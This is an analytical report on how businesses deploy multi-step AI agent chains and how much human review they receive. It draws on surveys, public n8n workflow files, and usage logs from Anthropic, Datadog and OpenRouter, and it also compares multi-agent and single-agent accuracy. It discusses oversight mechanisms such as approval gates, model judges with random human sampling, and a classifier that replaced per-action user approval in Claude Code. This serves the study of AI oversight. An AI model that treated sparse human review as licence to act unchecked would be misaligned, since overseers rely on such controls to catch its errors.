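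The paper describes 68% of systems as running at most ten steps "before human intervention", but the questionnaire asked how many steps could run "until user input is required". A customer-service system that answers a question in three steps and then waits for the customer's next message would count toward the 68%, even if nobody ever checks its answers. The chain in the lamp example might count too, since it finishes in a few steps and then waits for another claim.

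Human users may not review the system's output. Of the 67 systems, 52% mainly serve the company's own employees, who may know enough to spot a mistake. Another 40% mainly serve outside customers. A customer who receives 180 euros for an unbroken lamp, for example, is unlikely to report the error. The questionnaire included a question about whether users approve the system's solutions or merely observe it. The answers would have settled much of the uncertainty about users' role, but the paper doesn't report them.

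The 74% figure has a similar weakness. Respondents ticked every method that gave them confidence in their system's output, and the human methods included expert review, citation checks, crowd ratings and "red teaming", in which people try to make the system fail. A company could red-team its system once before launch, never read another output, and still count towards the 74%. The paper's abstract also says that 74% "depend primarily on" human evaluation, but respondents weren't asked which method was their main one.

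The interviews give firmer support, because teams could explain where people are involved. Several described experts who approve an agent's suggestion before it is carried out. This is a real safeguard, but it usually comes at the end, after several hand-offs that nobody has read. These accounts are compatible with Tang and colleagues' finding that approval gates are scarce in public n8n files, since a person may review a draft or a report outside the workflow.

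### Pairing a judging model with people

A language model used as a validator is often called an LLM judge. The 52% in the table includes judges as well as systems that generate several answers and compare them, or estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities. About three-quarters of the respondents who used any of these methods also reported using a human method, which leaves roughly four of the 31 systems with a model as checker and no human check.

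Every interviewed team that used a judge combined it with human review. Pan and colleagues report that at the insurance team and another that helps cloud engineers, the judge gives each response a confidence score. An expert reads the responses with low scores and a random sample of those with high scores.

Unlike the escalation, the random sample covers claims the judge did not flag, but it catches few of the errors among them. Suppose a chain handles 1,000 claims a day. The judge gives 100 of them low scores, and experts read all 100, plus 45 chosen at random from the other 900. If 18 of those 900 are wrong, the experts will find about one of them each day and the rest will go through.

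After 20 days, the experts will have read 900 randomly chosen claims that the judge accepted and found about 18 errors. They can estimate that the error rate for accepted claims is between about 1.3% and 3.1%. If that is too high, the company can escalate more cases. Without the sample, the experts would see only escalated cases and would learn nothing about the claims the judge wrongly accepted.

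The measured rate will be too low if the experts see only what the judge saw and accept the same errors. The interviews also don't show how well the judges' confidence scores identify wrong answers, or what share of high-scoring responses the teams read.

### Will people stay in the loop?

Pan and colleagues think human involvement may "endure as a deliberate design principle" rather than serve as a stopgap until models improve. Their interviews show that teams want people involved now because test sets are expensive and, outside software development, there is often no quick way to find out whether an answer was right. The insurance team may learn of a mistake only when a patient's approval is delayed or money is lost.

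Better models and tests could weaken those reasons. Other reasons, such as Tencent's wish to know who approved a change to shared infrastructure, are more durable. The study covered current practice, so the claim about the future is a reasonable guess that goes beyond the data.

In its 2026 surveys of organisations with at least 100 employees, VentureBeat repeatedly asked whether they would let an autonomous agent put a code or system change into production on automated test results alone. Plumb (2026) reports in *The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* that, among organisations that deploy agents, the share that allowed this for some changes or was building towards it fell from 75% in July to 56% in August. The share that expected to keep human review for the foreseeable future rose from 20% to 42%.

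The August survey had 140 respondents, about 118 of whom worked at organisations that deploy agents. The July survey had 108 respondents, according to *85% of companies burned by an AI mistake are racing to cut* (2026), a summary of the results by the consultancy Renascence. If a similar proportion of them worked at organisations that deploy agents, the July figure is based on about 91 people. With groups of that size, chance alone would produce a gap this large about once in 200 times, and the 95% confidence interval for the fall is roughly 6 to 32 percentage points. The fall would be statistically significant even if only half of the July respondents worked at such organisations.

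The June results also make it less likely that the July result was a fluke. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* reports that 66% of all 157 respondents allowed such changes or were building towards them. Another 22% ruled them out, and the remaining 11% or so presumably had no agents or didn't know. Without that last group, the June figure is about 75%, the same as in July.

So random noise is an unlikely explanation, but this calculation assumes that each month's respondents were drawn at random from the same population. They were separate groups of VentureBeat readers and panel members who chose to take part. More of the August group had the final say over AI purchases (53%, up from 44%). That shouldn't have caused the fall, because in July such people were more willing than average to drop human review, and the share of them willing to do so fell from 88% to 61%.

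Use of OpenAI's built-in testing tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt new tools that fast, so the August survey probably reached different kinds of companies. Plumb acknowledges that respondents selected themselves but still sees a "meaningful shift within the surveyed organizations". The surveys don't support that claim, because they did not follow the same organisations from one month to the next.

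The change was also mostly in what companies planned to do. Among all respondents, the share that already allowed unreviewed changes fell from 34% in June to 27% in August, which could easily be chance. The share building towards allowing them fell from 33% to 20%. Companies may well have become more cautious over the summer, but there is little evidence that many reinstated a human check they had removed.

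The question covers only one kind of action. A company could require review of every code change and still let a chain answer customers or pay small refunds unattended. Another result from the June survey is more relevant to chains in daily use. Only 23% of respondents had live monitoring that assessed whether an agent's answers were right, while 51% monitored only whether it was running, how fast and at what cost. Half also said that in the past year they had released an agent or model feature that passed internal tests and then failed a customer.

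Other surveys find the same mixture of ambition and caution. *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (Agile Brand Guide, 2026) reports that in a poll for Riverbed, which sells IT monitoring software, 90% of respondents planned to pursue "autonomous IT" and 77% required human approval. These positions are compatible, since a manager can automate the work and still require a person to approve it.

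### Why the figures vary so much

Surveys of how many companies use agents give very different results. *Enterprise agents struggle to reach production or find adoption* cites a McKinsey survey in which fewer than 10% of respondents had agents beyond the pilot stage. In a 2026 survey by Writer, which sells AI software to companies, 97% of executives said their company had deployed agents in the past year.

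The gap is partly due to different definitions of "agent". McKinsey left out off-the-shelf tools. *Wall Street is debating the AI buildout. Enterprises just answered*, a VentureBeat article that quotes the 97% figure, argues that such surveys count anything a company calls an agent. It proposes asking how many systems can complete a multi-step task without a person directing each step. That test would exclude a chatbot if an employee reads its every answer.

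Deloitte surveyed 501 senior managers and executives in five industries in the United States between April and June 2026. Deloitte says it included only organisations that were at least piloting agents, so the results can't show how common agents are. Many of the answers are forecasts. For example, 43% of respondents expected agents to cause significant job disruption at their organisation within about 18 months. These forecasts are useful evidence of what executives expect, and may influence what they do, but they are weak evidence of what will happen.

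Pan and colleagues publish their full questionnaire, which makes the weaknesses of their sample easier to see. They found many respondents through professional networks, an online course and events such as an agent summit at Berkeley that drew 2,000 students, researchers and industry insiders (Goldman, 2025, *From OpenAI to Nvidia, researchers agree*). People who attend such events may build more ambitious systems than most, but companies that let their engineers give interviews may be unusually careful. Respondents who had worked on several systems also had to pick the one they knew best or the one closest to production, which favours projects that went well.

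The study's interview and survey results sometimes differ. Only 3 of the 20 interviewed teams used an outside framework (a ready-made software kit for building agents), compared with 61% of survey respondents. Three-quarters of the interviewed teams came from mature or late-stage organisations, which can afford to write their own. They may also differ from smaller companies in other ways, including how much human review they can pay for.

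The answers are also dated. Interviewed teams named Claude Sonnet 4, Claude Opus 4.1 and OpenAI's o3 as the best models available to them in 2025, and Marshall says a new best model now arrives every few months. A limit of ten steps that made sense with those models may be needlessly strict today, or teams may have kept it because it works. The paper presents its results as evidence of how teams approach the problem "rather than as fixed prevalence estimates".

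Surveys and interviews are most useful for learning why builders make the choices they do. A log could show that a company runs two versions of a model, but an engineer had to explain that the newer one broke the workflow. These methods reveal less about what happens day to day. An engineer who says that experts review low-confidence cases is describing how the system should work, and may not know how often an expert approves a case without opening the documents. Pan and colleagues say they are working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could check such answers against what the systems and their reviewers do.

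## Usage records and published workflow files

Workflow files show how someone connected a chain's components, and usage records, such as logs of tool calls, show what the components did when they ran. Neither source depends on what builders say in an interview. But a file may describe a chain that never ran, and a log rarely shows whether anyone read the result. Most of the logs also belong to companies that sell models, access to models or monitoring software, and these companies decide which figures to publish.

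### From a model to an outside action

Tang and colleagues analysed 6,003 public n8n workflows, each with at least one language model component, after removing duplicates and files with fewer than two working steps. Only 23% run in a straight line. Most of the rest branch, loop or consist of several separate parts.

To see where a model's output can go, the team's software started at each model in a file and followed the connections forward for up to six steps. It looked for an external action, meaning any step that touches an outside service, such as an email, a Slack message or a database entry. It then recorded what was between the model and the action.

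A workflow often has several such paths but receives only one label. It is "human-gated" if at least one path has an approval step. Otherwise, it is "logic-gated" if at least one path has a condition, a parser or another control step.

| Between the model and an outside action | Workflows | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Logic, parsing or checks, but no approval step | 2,509 | 41.80% |
| No control step of any kind | 1,592 | 26.52% |
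| An approval step | 167 | 2.78% |
| No path to an action found | 1,363 | 22.71% |
| No traceable model step | 372 | 6.20% |

A model's output can reach an action in 4,268 of these workflows, and 3.9% of those have an approval step on at least one path. The 3.9% figure is generous in one respect, because a workflow that asks for approval before posting to the company blog but emails customers without asking still counts as human-gated.

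The software could also have missed some gates, because it recognised only approval-type steps and explicit phrases such as "wait for approval". But Tang and colleagues checked 200 workflows by hand and report that the labels were right. If they picked those workflows at random, the software is unlikely to have missed gates in more than about 1.5% of the files, so even a perfect detector would find gates in few of them.

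Workflows labeled "logic-gated" can be less safe than the label suggests, because the logic doesn't have to check whether the model was right. A workflow qualifies if it has a parser that splits the model's text into fields, or a condition that sends billing questions to one address and complaints to another.

The definition of an action is also broad. A summary posted to a colleague in Slack counts the same as an email to a customer, although the colleague may be the person who reviews it. The Gmail workflow described earlier, which saves replies as drafts for a person to send, would probably count too, because it writes to an outside service. In cases like these, a person reviews the output, but the workflow file doesn't show it.

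### Error handling that misses wrong answers

About 30% of the workflows (1,829) have some form of error handling. To find out how much of it concerned the models, Tang and colleagues traced back from each error-handling step or setting until they reached a model, a tool or another error handler. The search led back to a model in only 684 workflows, 11% of the total.

Most of this error handling would not catch a wrong answer. The most common settings make n8n continue after an error, retry the step, or still produce output when the normal data is missing. Steps that deliberately stop the workflow or start a separate error routine make up less than 5% of the total. All of these mechanisms respond when a step fails, for example because a service is down, so they would not catch a model that misreads an amount but completes its step normally.

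Some of the settings can make a failure worse. If the workflow continues after a model call fails, the next component may receive an empty field and treat it as a real value.

Public templates are a poor sample of running systems. Many are tutorials or demonstrations, which may leave out the approval step to keep the example short. A company that copies such a template might add one or run the template unchanged. Counting templates also gives one that nobody uses the same weight as one that thousands of companies use.

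One public template was built to demonstrate a human gate. It sends a model's draft to a reviewer through Slack or email, publishes it if the reviewer approves, and passes the case to a manager if nobody responds in time. Any gate needs a rule for when nobody responds, because otherwise the chain may stop whenever the reviewer is away.

### Which errors an invoice workflow catches

Another template tracks invoices and payments. Someone uploads an invoice to Slack, and text-recognition software converts it to plain text. Claude then extracts fields such as the supplier, the total and the amount due. Ordinary code cleans up Claude's answer, finds the structured part and puts the numbers into a standard form.

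The workflow then checks the uploaded files for duplicates and searches for an existing record in a database in the note-taking app Notion. Han explains in *Automated invoice payment tracking with OCR, Claude AI, Slack & Notion DB* that it searches mainly by invoice number and falls back on the total and the dates. Depending on what it finds, it may create a new record marked as paid, unpaid or partly paid. In ambiguous cases, it sends a message to Slack and waits for a person to approve the invoice as paid, approve it as unpaid, or archive it.

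The table applies these checks to some invented errors.

| Error | Result |
|---|---|
| Claude puts formatting marks around its answer | Code removes them |
| Someone uploads the same invoice twice | The duplicate check marks the copy |
| The invoice is already in the database | The search finds the record |
| Text recognition garbles the invoice number on a second copy | The fallback search may find the record |
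| Text recognition turns 1,840 euros into 7,840 on a new invoice | No check catches it |
| Claude enters the subtotal as the total | No check catches it |

For the invoice for 1,840 euros, Claude receives the text "7,840" and never sees the original file, so it correctly copies the wrong number. The code accepts it because 7,840 is a valid number. The database search finds no earlier invoice because this one is new. Nothing about the case is ambiguous, so the workflow creates a record with the wrong total without human review.

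A second model that read the same text would accept it too. Adding up the line items and comparing the sum with the total would catch this mistake if the text recognition had read the items correctly. Comparing the invoice with the company's own purchase order would catch more mistakes. Tang and colleagues similarly find that the existing checks deal with malformed, inconsistent, duplicate or ambiguous outputs but do not fully compare the extracted fields with the original invoice.

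The workflow only updates records, so whoever makes the payment may still notice a mistake. If the company later connects the database to its bank, that chance disappears, even though the invoice workflow hasn't changed.

### Nearly a million tool calls

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines a random sample of 998,481 tool calls made through the company's public API, which developers use to build Claude into their own software. Privacy rules prevented staff from inspecting the calls by hand, so Claude classified each one using the developer's instructions and the conversation up to that point.

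By this estimate, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls. Only 0.8% of the actions looked irreversible, such as sending an email to a customer.

The 73% is probably too high. When staff tested the classifier, it was nearly always right when it reported that no person was involved, but it sometimes reported a person where there was none. For example, an agent that moderates users' messages reads human writing, but none of those users is supervising it. Anthropic therefore treats its estimates of human involvement as upper bounds. The estimates could also be too low, because a customer's staff may review the results in software that Anthropic can't observe.

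The 0.8% is a share of calls, not of tasks, and a single task can involve many calls. An agent might look up an order, a delivery date and a policy before it issues one refund. If tasks averaged 20 calls, and none had more than one irreversible call, then 0.8% of calls would amount to 16% of tasks. Some of the actions also may not have been real. The sample includes cryptocurrency trades that may never have gone through, and the researchers believe many apparent thefts of data were security tests.

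Software engineering accounts for nearly half of the calls, and no other field exceeds a few per cent. Sampling by call also gives extra weight to agents that make many small edits in a row. The averages therefore describe coding tools better than they describe systems that handle refunds or invoices.

Human involvement was lower on harder tasks, which is roughly the opposite of escalation. It fell from 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, to 67% on complex ones, such as writing a compiler. This may be because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, or because experienced users, who supervise less closely, set more of the complex tasks.

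### Approving less and interrupting more

Anthropic can follow whole sessions in Claude Code, its own coding agent. At the time of the study, the agent asked the user by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned on full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn is the agent's work between two messages from the user. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary.

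That is plausible, but the logs can't show whether anyone was watching during the other 91% of turns. The researchers acknowledge that the rise could also come from experienced users setting harder tasks. Many interruptions had little to do with catching mistakes. About 32% supplied technical context or corrections, and 17% came from users who found the agent slow, stuck or excessive.

The study uses this interpretation to argue against rules requiring a person to approve every action. It may be right that such rules would add friction without much safety. But the company sells agents and gains when customers let them run longer, so a little caution is warranted when it interprets an ambiguous result in its own favor.

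A later study, Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), covers about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions up to April 2026. Each user message led to about ten actions on average. People made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but 20% of the decisions about how to do it. The study leaves out non-interactive use, which it describes as "a substantial share of activity". That is the use most like an unattended chain, and these figures don't measure how closely people supervise it.

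The best update is Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026). Users approved 97% of the agent's requests for permission, and 25% of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. Most requests probably concerned harmless commands, so the high approval rate doesn't prove that users were careless. However, the same users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval. They may read plans more carefully than repeated requests to run commands, though a plan also gives them more to disagree with.

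In the same post, the company announced that Claude Code would no longer ask for approval by default. Since 14 August, new sessions on the company's individual and team plans have used a classifier to review each tool call, unless the user or an administrator has chosen another setting. The classifier blocks calls that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in one session, the agent goes back to asking the user for approval. In an October update, the company announced the same default for most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans.

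A validator has replaced a human gate, with a person as the fallback. The older auto-approval figures are out of date because they come from a time when users had to opt in to less supervision, and many users now get it by default.

### Records from Datadog

Datadog sells software that monitors other companies' systems, and its *State of AI Engineering* uses technical records from more than a thousand customers whose software calls language models. More than 70% of these customers use three or more models, and the share using more than six nearly doubled in a year.

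This doesn't mean that most of them combine three models in one chain. Separate teams may have chosen different models, and the report also finds that organisations are slow to retire old ones. In March 2026, OpenAI's GPT-4o was still the most common model in the records, although much newer ones were available.

Datadog reports that the share of organisations using an agent framework rose from about 9% in early 2025 to almost 18% at the start of 2026. It detects frameworks from the software packages an application depends on, so it misses chains that companies write from scratch, as most of the teams Pan and colleagues interviewed had done.

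The report also finds that 59% of requests to agentic applications made only one service call, and 18% made three or more. Datadog concludes that most agents are still "monolithic", meaning they run as one program instead of several connected services. The figures suggest that chains spread across several services are still a minority. They are a poor guide to the number of steps in a chain, because a single program can run many model and tool calls in sequence.

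In February 2026, 5% of model calls returned an error, and 60% of those errors occurred because the customer had exceeded a limit on requests. In March, the error rate was 2%, and almost a third of errors had this cause. A builder can use these figures to plan for retries and spare capacity, but not to judge accuracy, because a call that returns a wrong answer counts as a success.

Datadog's customers use cloud services more heavily than most companies, and Datadog describes them as more serious about their infrastructure. They may well run more complicated systems than the average business. Datadog also sells monitoring tools, and it repeatedly advises companies in the report to monitor their agents more closely.

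### Records from OpenRouter

OpenRouter gives developers access to hundreds of models through one connection, so its records cover many model makers. However, it handles only roughly 1% of the world's model use, according to the trade blog SaaStr's report on a talk by OpenRouter's chief operating officer, Chris Clark. The company has a commercial interest in the growth of agents, which use far more tokens than people do. The payments company Stripe acquired OpenRouter in November, according to EconoTimes' *OpenRouter finds AI agents drive most token use on its platform* (2026).

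In *State of AI*, Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues (2025), a team from OpenRouter and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, analysed about 100 trillion tokens from the OpenRouter platform. They found that a rising share of tokens was in requests that ended with a tool call, and concluded that the median request was now part of "a structured, agent-like loop". The evidence doesn't support this conclusion, because a request with 100,000 tokens counts a hundred times as much as a request with 1,000 in a token total, but both count once in a median.

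OpenRouter's *State of AI, 2026* (2026) sorts API keys, the codes that identify a customer's application, into agentic, human and mixed by how they are used. In November 2026, agentic keys accounted for 79% of tokens and 54% of spending but only 21% of requests, so most requests came from human or mixed keys.

The gap between tokens and requests is large because an agent sends its history back to the model at every step. In October, the average request from an agentic key contained 86,200 tokens, compared with about 3,500 from a human key. OpenRouter's *Cache is Crucial* (2026) reports that just under 90% of agentic tokens in September were cached, meaning they repeated text the provider had already processed and stored. About 1% were new text written by the model.

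OpenRouter assigns the agentic and human labels by scoring each key on seven signals, including how often it calls tools, how many turns its conversations have and how quickly requests follow each other. It reports that agentic keys used a tool in 80% of requests and human keys in 1%, but much of this difference arises because tool use helps define the groups. OpenRouter warns that a person could be closely supervising an agentic key.

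A fixed workflow might even be labelled "human". For example, a chain might ask a model to sort each incoming email, then use ordinary code to forward it. This chain makes one short request at a time and calls no tools, so its requests would look much like those of a person asking occasional questions. OpenRouter's figures are therefore estimates of agent-like behaviour, and they may miss many simple chains.

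Clark has given other figures for tool calls. The share of requests to Anthropic's models that ended in a tool call rose from under 5% to more than 25% in about a year, according to an earlier SaaStr article. In the later talk, Clark said developers offered tools in about 55% of requests to one unnamed family of leading models, and 46% of the models' replies ended in a tool call.

### Why the figures on human review disagree

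Depending on the source, people review almost three-quarters of AI systems or almost none of them.

| Source | What it counts | Share | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | 31 deployed systems | 74% | Any human method of checking, possibly only before launch |
| Anthropic | 998,481 tool calls | 73% | Any apparent human involvement |
| VentureBeat, August | About 118 organisations that deploy agents | 42% | Expecting to keep human review of production changes |
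| Tang and colleagues | 6,003 public workflows | 2.78% | An approval step before an outside action |

The 74% and 73% are close by coincidence and do not confirm each other. Suppose a company has a coding agent that makes 1,000 tool calls a day while an engineer watches, and ten small workflows that each make five calls a day with nobody watching. A person is involved in 95% of the company's tool calls but supervises only one of its eleven systems, or 9%. Both figures are correct, but quoting only the 95% would give a very misleading picture of the ten workflows.

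The standards for human involvement differ just as much. An engineer who asks an agent for a change and reads the result would probably count as involved in Anthropic's data, but would count as a gate in an n8n file only if the workflow stopped and waited for approval.

The figures suggest that people are present around most agent activity, particularly in coding, where they set the task and see the result. They approve individual actions much less often, and Claude Code no longer requires this by default. Small automations that connect an inbox to another app probably get the least supervision. They are also the hardest to study, because their builders seldom attend agent conferences and they make too few calls to have much effect on a sample of tool calls. The best evidence about them here is the n8n files, which are only templates.

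### Are chains becoming the norm?

The trend is clearly upwards. EconoTimes' *Agentic-Labeled Keys Accounted for 76% of OpenRouter's October Token Volume* (2026) reports that the agentic share was 8% a year earlier. Framework use among Datadog's customers nearly doubled over a similar period. Some of this growth may come from new customers who arrived with agents already built, since OpenRouter's total token count grew 25-fold in a year. That would still be growth in the use of chains, but it wouldn't show that existing users had switched to them.

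Whether chains are already the norm depends on the unit of measurement. On OpenRouter, agents account for most tokens, a small majority of spending and a minority of requests. Their share of tasks is smaller still, because an agent can make many requests to complete one task. If one agent makes ten tool calls and then gives its answer, and eleven people each ask a model one question, the model produces 22 replies, ten of which end in a tool call. That is 45%, close to Clark's figure for one model family, but only one of the twelve tasks involved an agent.

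A broad version of the claim is probably true for business software. A company that builds a model into its product usually has code that prepares the input and uses the output, which makes a chain under the definition used here. System prompts contain builders' standing instructions, policies and guidance on tools. Datadog estimates that they made up 69% of the text its customers sent to models in March, a pattern that people typing questions into an empty chat window would not produce.

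There is no good evidence for the narrower claim that most business systems now act without anyone reading the output. The n8n study comes closest, with 68% of its workflows able to take an outside action without an approval step. But people use n8n specifically to connect apps, so the study can't show how common such connections are elsewhere. An "action" may also be a message to the person who makes the decision.

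These records miss most personal chat, because someone who uses ChatGPT or Gemini in its own app doesn't send requests through OpenRouter or Anthropic's API. Even on OpenRouter, a developers' platform, conversation was a large part of use in 2025. Aubakirova and colleagues found that role-play, such as interactive stories and games, made up about 52% of tokens on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The records therefore can't show that chains have replaced chat in most people's use of AI.

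The distinction is also getting harder to draw because chat products now contain chains. A person who asks an app about train times sees one reply, but the model may have called a search tool, and a filter may have screened the question. The user can judge a reply before acting on it, but if the app can also send messages or change files, its settings determine whether the user reviews those actions before they happen. In most Claude apps on individual and team plans, the default is now an automated check of each action rather than review by the user.

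## Why builders choose chains over a single model

In *The shift from models to compound AI systems* (2024), Zaharia, Khattab and colleagues made an influential early case for chains. They observed that the best AI results increasingly came from systems with several components, and predicted that this would remain true as models improved.

"The Shift from Models to Compound AI Systems" (2024) gives four reasons for combining components instead of relying on a single model. Builders can often raise quality faster by redesigning a system than by waiting for a better model. Search tools and databases can supply current data and respect each user's access rights. Builders can control a system more easily than a model, for example by filtering outputs. And since each model has a fixed price and quality, builders who want something cheaper or more thorough have to combine components.

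Nearly three years later, the arguments about data and control have held up best, because they don't depend on how good the models are. The cost argument still holds if a component in the chain can separate easy cases from hard ones.

The argument about quality has held up less well. Zaharia and colleagues imagined a model that solves 30% of coding-contest problems. Tripling its training budget might raise this to 35%, while a system that generates many programs and tests each one might reach 80%. This approach still works where software can run the tests, but models have improved much faster than the example assumed.

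### Current data and the power to act

A model is trained on a fixed set of data, which won't include recent events such as whether a particular lamp shipped yesterday. A better model would have the same limit. The chain has to look up the shipment, and it needs a tool call to issue a refund.

Access rights are another reason to keep data outside the model. If a company trained a model on all its files, the model might reveal the contents of a confidential file to any employee who asked. A search tool can check the user's permissions and return only the files that person may open.

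Lorica describes how Trane Technologies connected an agent to live data from heating and cooling equipment so technicians could ask questions in ordinary language. In the company's own benchmark, a diagnosis that used to take 20 minutes took about 20 seconds. This is a single internal result with no error rate, but the value of the live data is hard to dispute, because a model without it could only have described how such equipment usually fails.

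### Sending easy steps to cheaper models

Many steps in a chain are simple, such as sorting an email into one of five categories, and a small model may do them as well as a large one. A common design sends every case to a cheap model first and passes the doubtful ones to a stronger model. If the cheap model costs a fraction r of the strong model's price, and the chain passes on a share e of cases, the chain costs r + e times as much as using the strong model for every case.

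Suppose a shop handles 1,000 claims a day, the strong model costs 2 euro cents a claim, and the cheap one costs a tenth of that. These prices are invented, but their ratio matters more than their level. The strong model alone would cost €20 a day. If the chain runs every claim through the cheap model and passes 30% on to the strong one, the shop pays €2 for the cheap model and €6 for the strong one, or €8 in total. The chain saves money as long as it passes on fewer than 90% of claims.

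Routing saves 60%, but that is only €12 a day. One extra wrong refund of €180 would cancel 15 days of savings. Routing makes most sense where volumes are very high or mistakes cost little.

Zaharia and colleagues cite their own research on FrugalGPT, a routing method that could match the best model's quality at up to 90% lower cost. The 90% saving is the best case, and the method learns its routing from examples, which a small company may not have.

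Recent experience is mixed. *Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2026) describes an experiment at Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin. A fast, cheap model did the work and could send problems it classed as tricky to a stronger one, Claude Sonnet 4.5. This saved time and money, but the cheap model was poor at identifying when it needed help and at choosing which questions to send. A later version did better, though still not as well as Cognition wanted. The arrangement worked well when both models were strong and each handled what it was best at, such as debugging or writing tests, but using two strong models gives up much of the saving.

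Kim and colleagues found a similar problem in a side experiment on web research. They built seven systems in which an orchestrator directed agents running on a different model from its own, usually a weaker or stronger one from the same company. On average, these systems scored 12.6 percentage points lower than systems that used only the stronger model.

### Control over what the system can do

A builder who wants no automatic refunds above €200 can put that limit in the model's prompt or in code. The model will usually follow the prompt, but the code will apply the limit every time. Zaharia and colleagues argue more generally that training influences a model's behaviour but can almost never guarantee that it will avoid a particular action.

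Chains give builders three main forms of control. Builders can fix the order of steps so that a check always runs before a payment. They can give each component its own permissions, so one that reads customers' emails does not need access to the bank account. They can also log what passes between components, so staff can find out where an error began.

Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* describes complaints from users of Claude's research feature that its agents missed obvious information. The engineers couldn't tell whether the agents had written bad search queries, chosen poor sources or run into broken tools. They could diagnose such failures systematically only after they began recording every step.

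An engineer at Lyft told Lorica that heavily scripted workflows can prevent agents from handling situations their developers did not foresee. Lyft sends cases involving fraud or safety to people but doesn't prescribe every step an agent takes. A builder can therefore limit what an agent is allowed to do and still let it choose its own steps.

None of this requires several models, because code can enforce permissions on a single agent. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) concludes that dividing work among agents is easiest to justify when the agents really differ, such as in their permissions, owners or verifiable expertise. Giving three copies of one model the job titles "planner", "researcher" and "critic" doesn't create such a difference.

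### Fit with existing work and reviewers' time

Companies already divide work into steps with forms, owners and approvals, and a chain can take over some of these steps without disturbing the rest. At Duke Energy, according to Lorica, agents coordinate the simulations used to plan the electrical grid, and engineers still review the results and make the decisions. HEMA, a Dutch retailer, built its assistant on a catalogue of internal systems it had maintained for years.

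A chain also lets people with different skills take responsibility for different parts. Lyft's customer-support experts write the prompts for simple issues, while engineers supply the tools and safeguards and review the prompts before use. The support experts can explain how to answer a complaint about refunds without knowing how to program a refund system.

A chain that copies an old process can preserve steps that no longer have a purpose. A company may have split a job between two departments because no employee had time to read the whole file. A model might be able to read all of it, in which case splitting the job only adds a hand-off.

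Builders also want to save time for the people who check the work, since cutting hours of human labour is one of the motives they report most often. Cognition has a second agent review the code that Devin writes. Yan reports that this reviewer finds an average of two bugs in each proposed change, about 58% of them severe, and that the two agents resolve most of these before a person opens the change. This is good evidence that the review finds real problems, but it doesn't show how much time people save, because Yan gives no figures for false alarms or for bugs that both agents miss.

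### Standard connectors

Before standards such as MCP, a company that wanted five applications to use 20 data sources might have needed 100 connections. With a shared standard, it needs one connector for each application and one for each source, or 25 in total, and other people may already have written most of them.

This has made chains available to people who are not programmers. Lorica describes an operations executive at Grand Isle Shipyard with no IT background who built about 20 agents for fleet safety and compliance. At MRH Trowe, about 400 employees gained access to a shared agent platform in its first month of production, at a reported cost of about $14 per user.

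Connecting a tool to a model doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. Anthropic's engineers warn that the descriptions of outside tools vary widely in quality. They built an agent that tried a faulty tool dozens of times and then rewrote the tool's description. Agents that used the new description finished their tasks in 40% less time. A builder who assembles a chain from ready-made connectors in an afternoon has probably not done this kind of testing.

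### Higher accuracy from more agents

Builders also hope that a chain will be right more often than a single model. Splitting a task gives each model a shorter prompt and a narrower job, as in early experiments on prompt chaining. Repeating a task lets the system compare several answers, so a mistake in one may not affect the result. However, both methods use more computation, and a single model also tends to do better when it can reason for longer, so a fair test must give the chain and the single model similar amounts of computation.

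Anthropic's research feature, which its engineers described in June 2025, uses several agents to answer a question. A lead agent reads the user's question, writes a plan, and saves it separately because the system cuts off any history longer than 200,000 tokens. It then creates subagents, usually three to five at a time, which search in parallel on separate tasks and return condensed findings. The lead agent combines these and decides whether to send out more subagents. At the end, another agent matches the claims in the report to their sources.

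On Anthropic's internal test, a team with Claude Opus 4 in the lead and Claude Sonnet 4 as subagents outperformed Opus 4 alone by 90.2%. This is a relative gain, so it could mean a rise from 40% to 76% or from 10% to 19%. One task was to name every board member of the information technology companies in the S&P 500. The team divided up the companies and found the answers, while the single agent searched slowly, one query at a time, and failed.

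The gain required many more tokens. Anthropic's agents typically use about four times as many tokens as a chat, and its multi-agent systems use about 15 times as many, which is nearly four times as many as a single agent. In a separate analysis of BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, the number of tokens alone explained 80% of the variation in performance. The engineers concluded that multi-agent systems help mainly because they can use enough tokens to answer hard questions.

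The 90.2% figure therefore doesn't show whether a team beats one agent with the same budget. But one agent may be unable to use that budget well, since its history would overflow its context window or the user would have to wait too long. Running subagents and tools in parallel cut research time by up to 90% for complex questions. A company might reasonably pay for the time saved even if dividing the work doesn't itself improve accuracy.

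Dividing the work also caused new errors. Early versions created 50 subagents for simple questions. When the lead agent gave the brief instruction "research the semiconductor shortage", one subagent studied the 2021 car-chip crisis while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains. Anthropic advised against using multi-agent systems for tasks whose parts depend heavily on each other, which at the time included most coding.

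### Kim and colleagues' 260 configurations

Kim and colleagues ran the broadest controlled comparison, testing nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic on six sets of tasks. One model was withdrawn before the last two sets, which left 260 combinations of model, task set and design. The prompts and tools were the same throughout, and the systems had similar reasoning budgets.

One study compared a single agent with four multi-agent designs. In the independent design, three agents worked separately and the system joined their outputs without comparing them or taking a vote. In the centralised design, an orchestrator directed three agents and checked their work. In the decentralised design, three agents debated as equals. The hybrid design used the centralised structure but also let agents send some messages directly to each other.

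| Task set | Single agent's success rate | Best multi-agent change | Worst reported change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% | +57% |
| Web research | 31.8% | +9.2% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 62.9% | +5.6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34.4% | +1.7% | −19.2% |
| Software repair | 52.2% | −2.1% | −14.9% |
| Planning in Minecraft | 56.8% | −39.1% | −70.0% |

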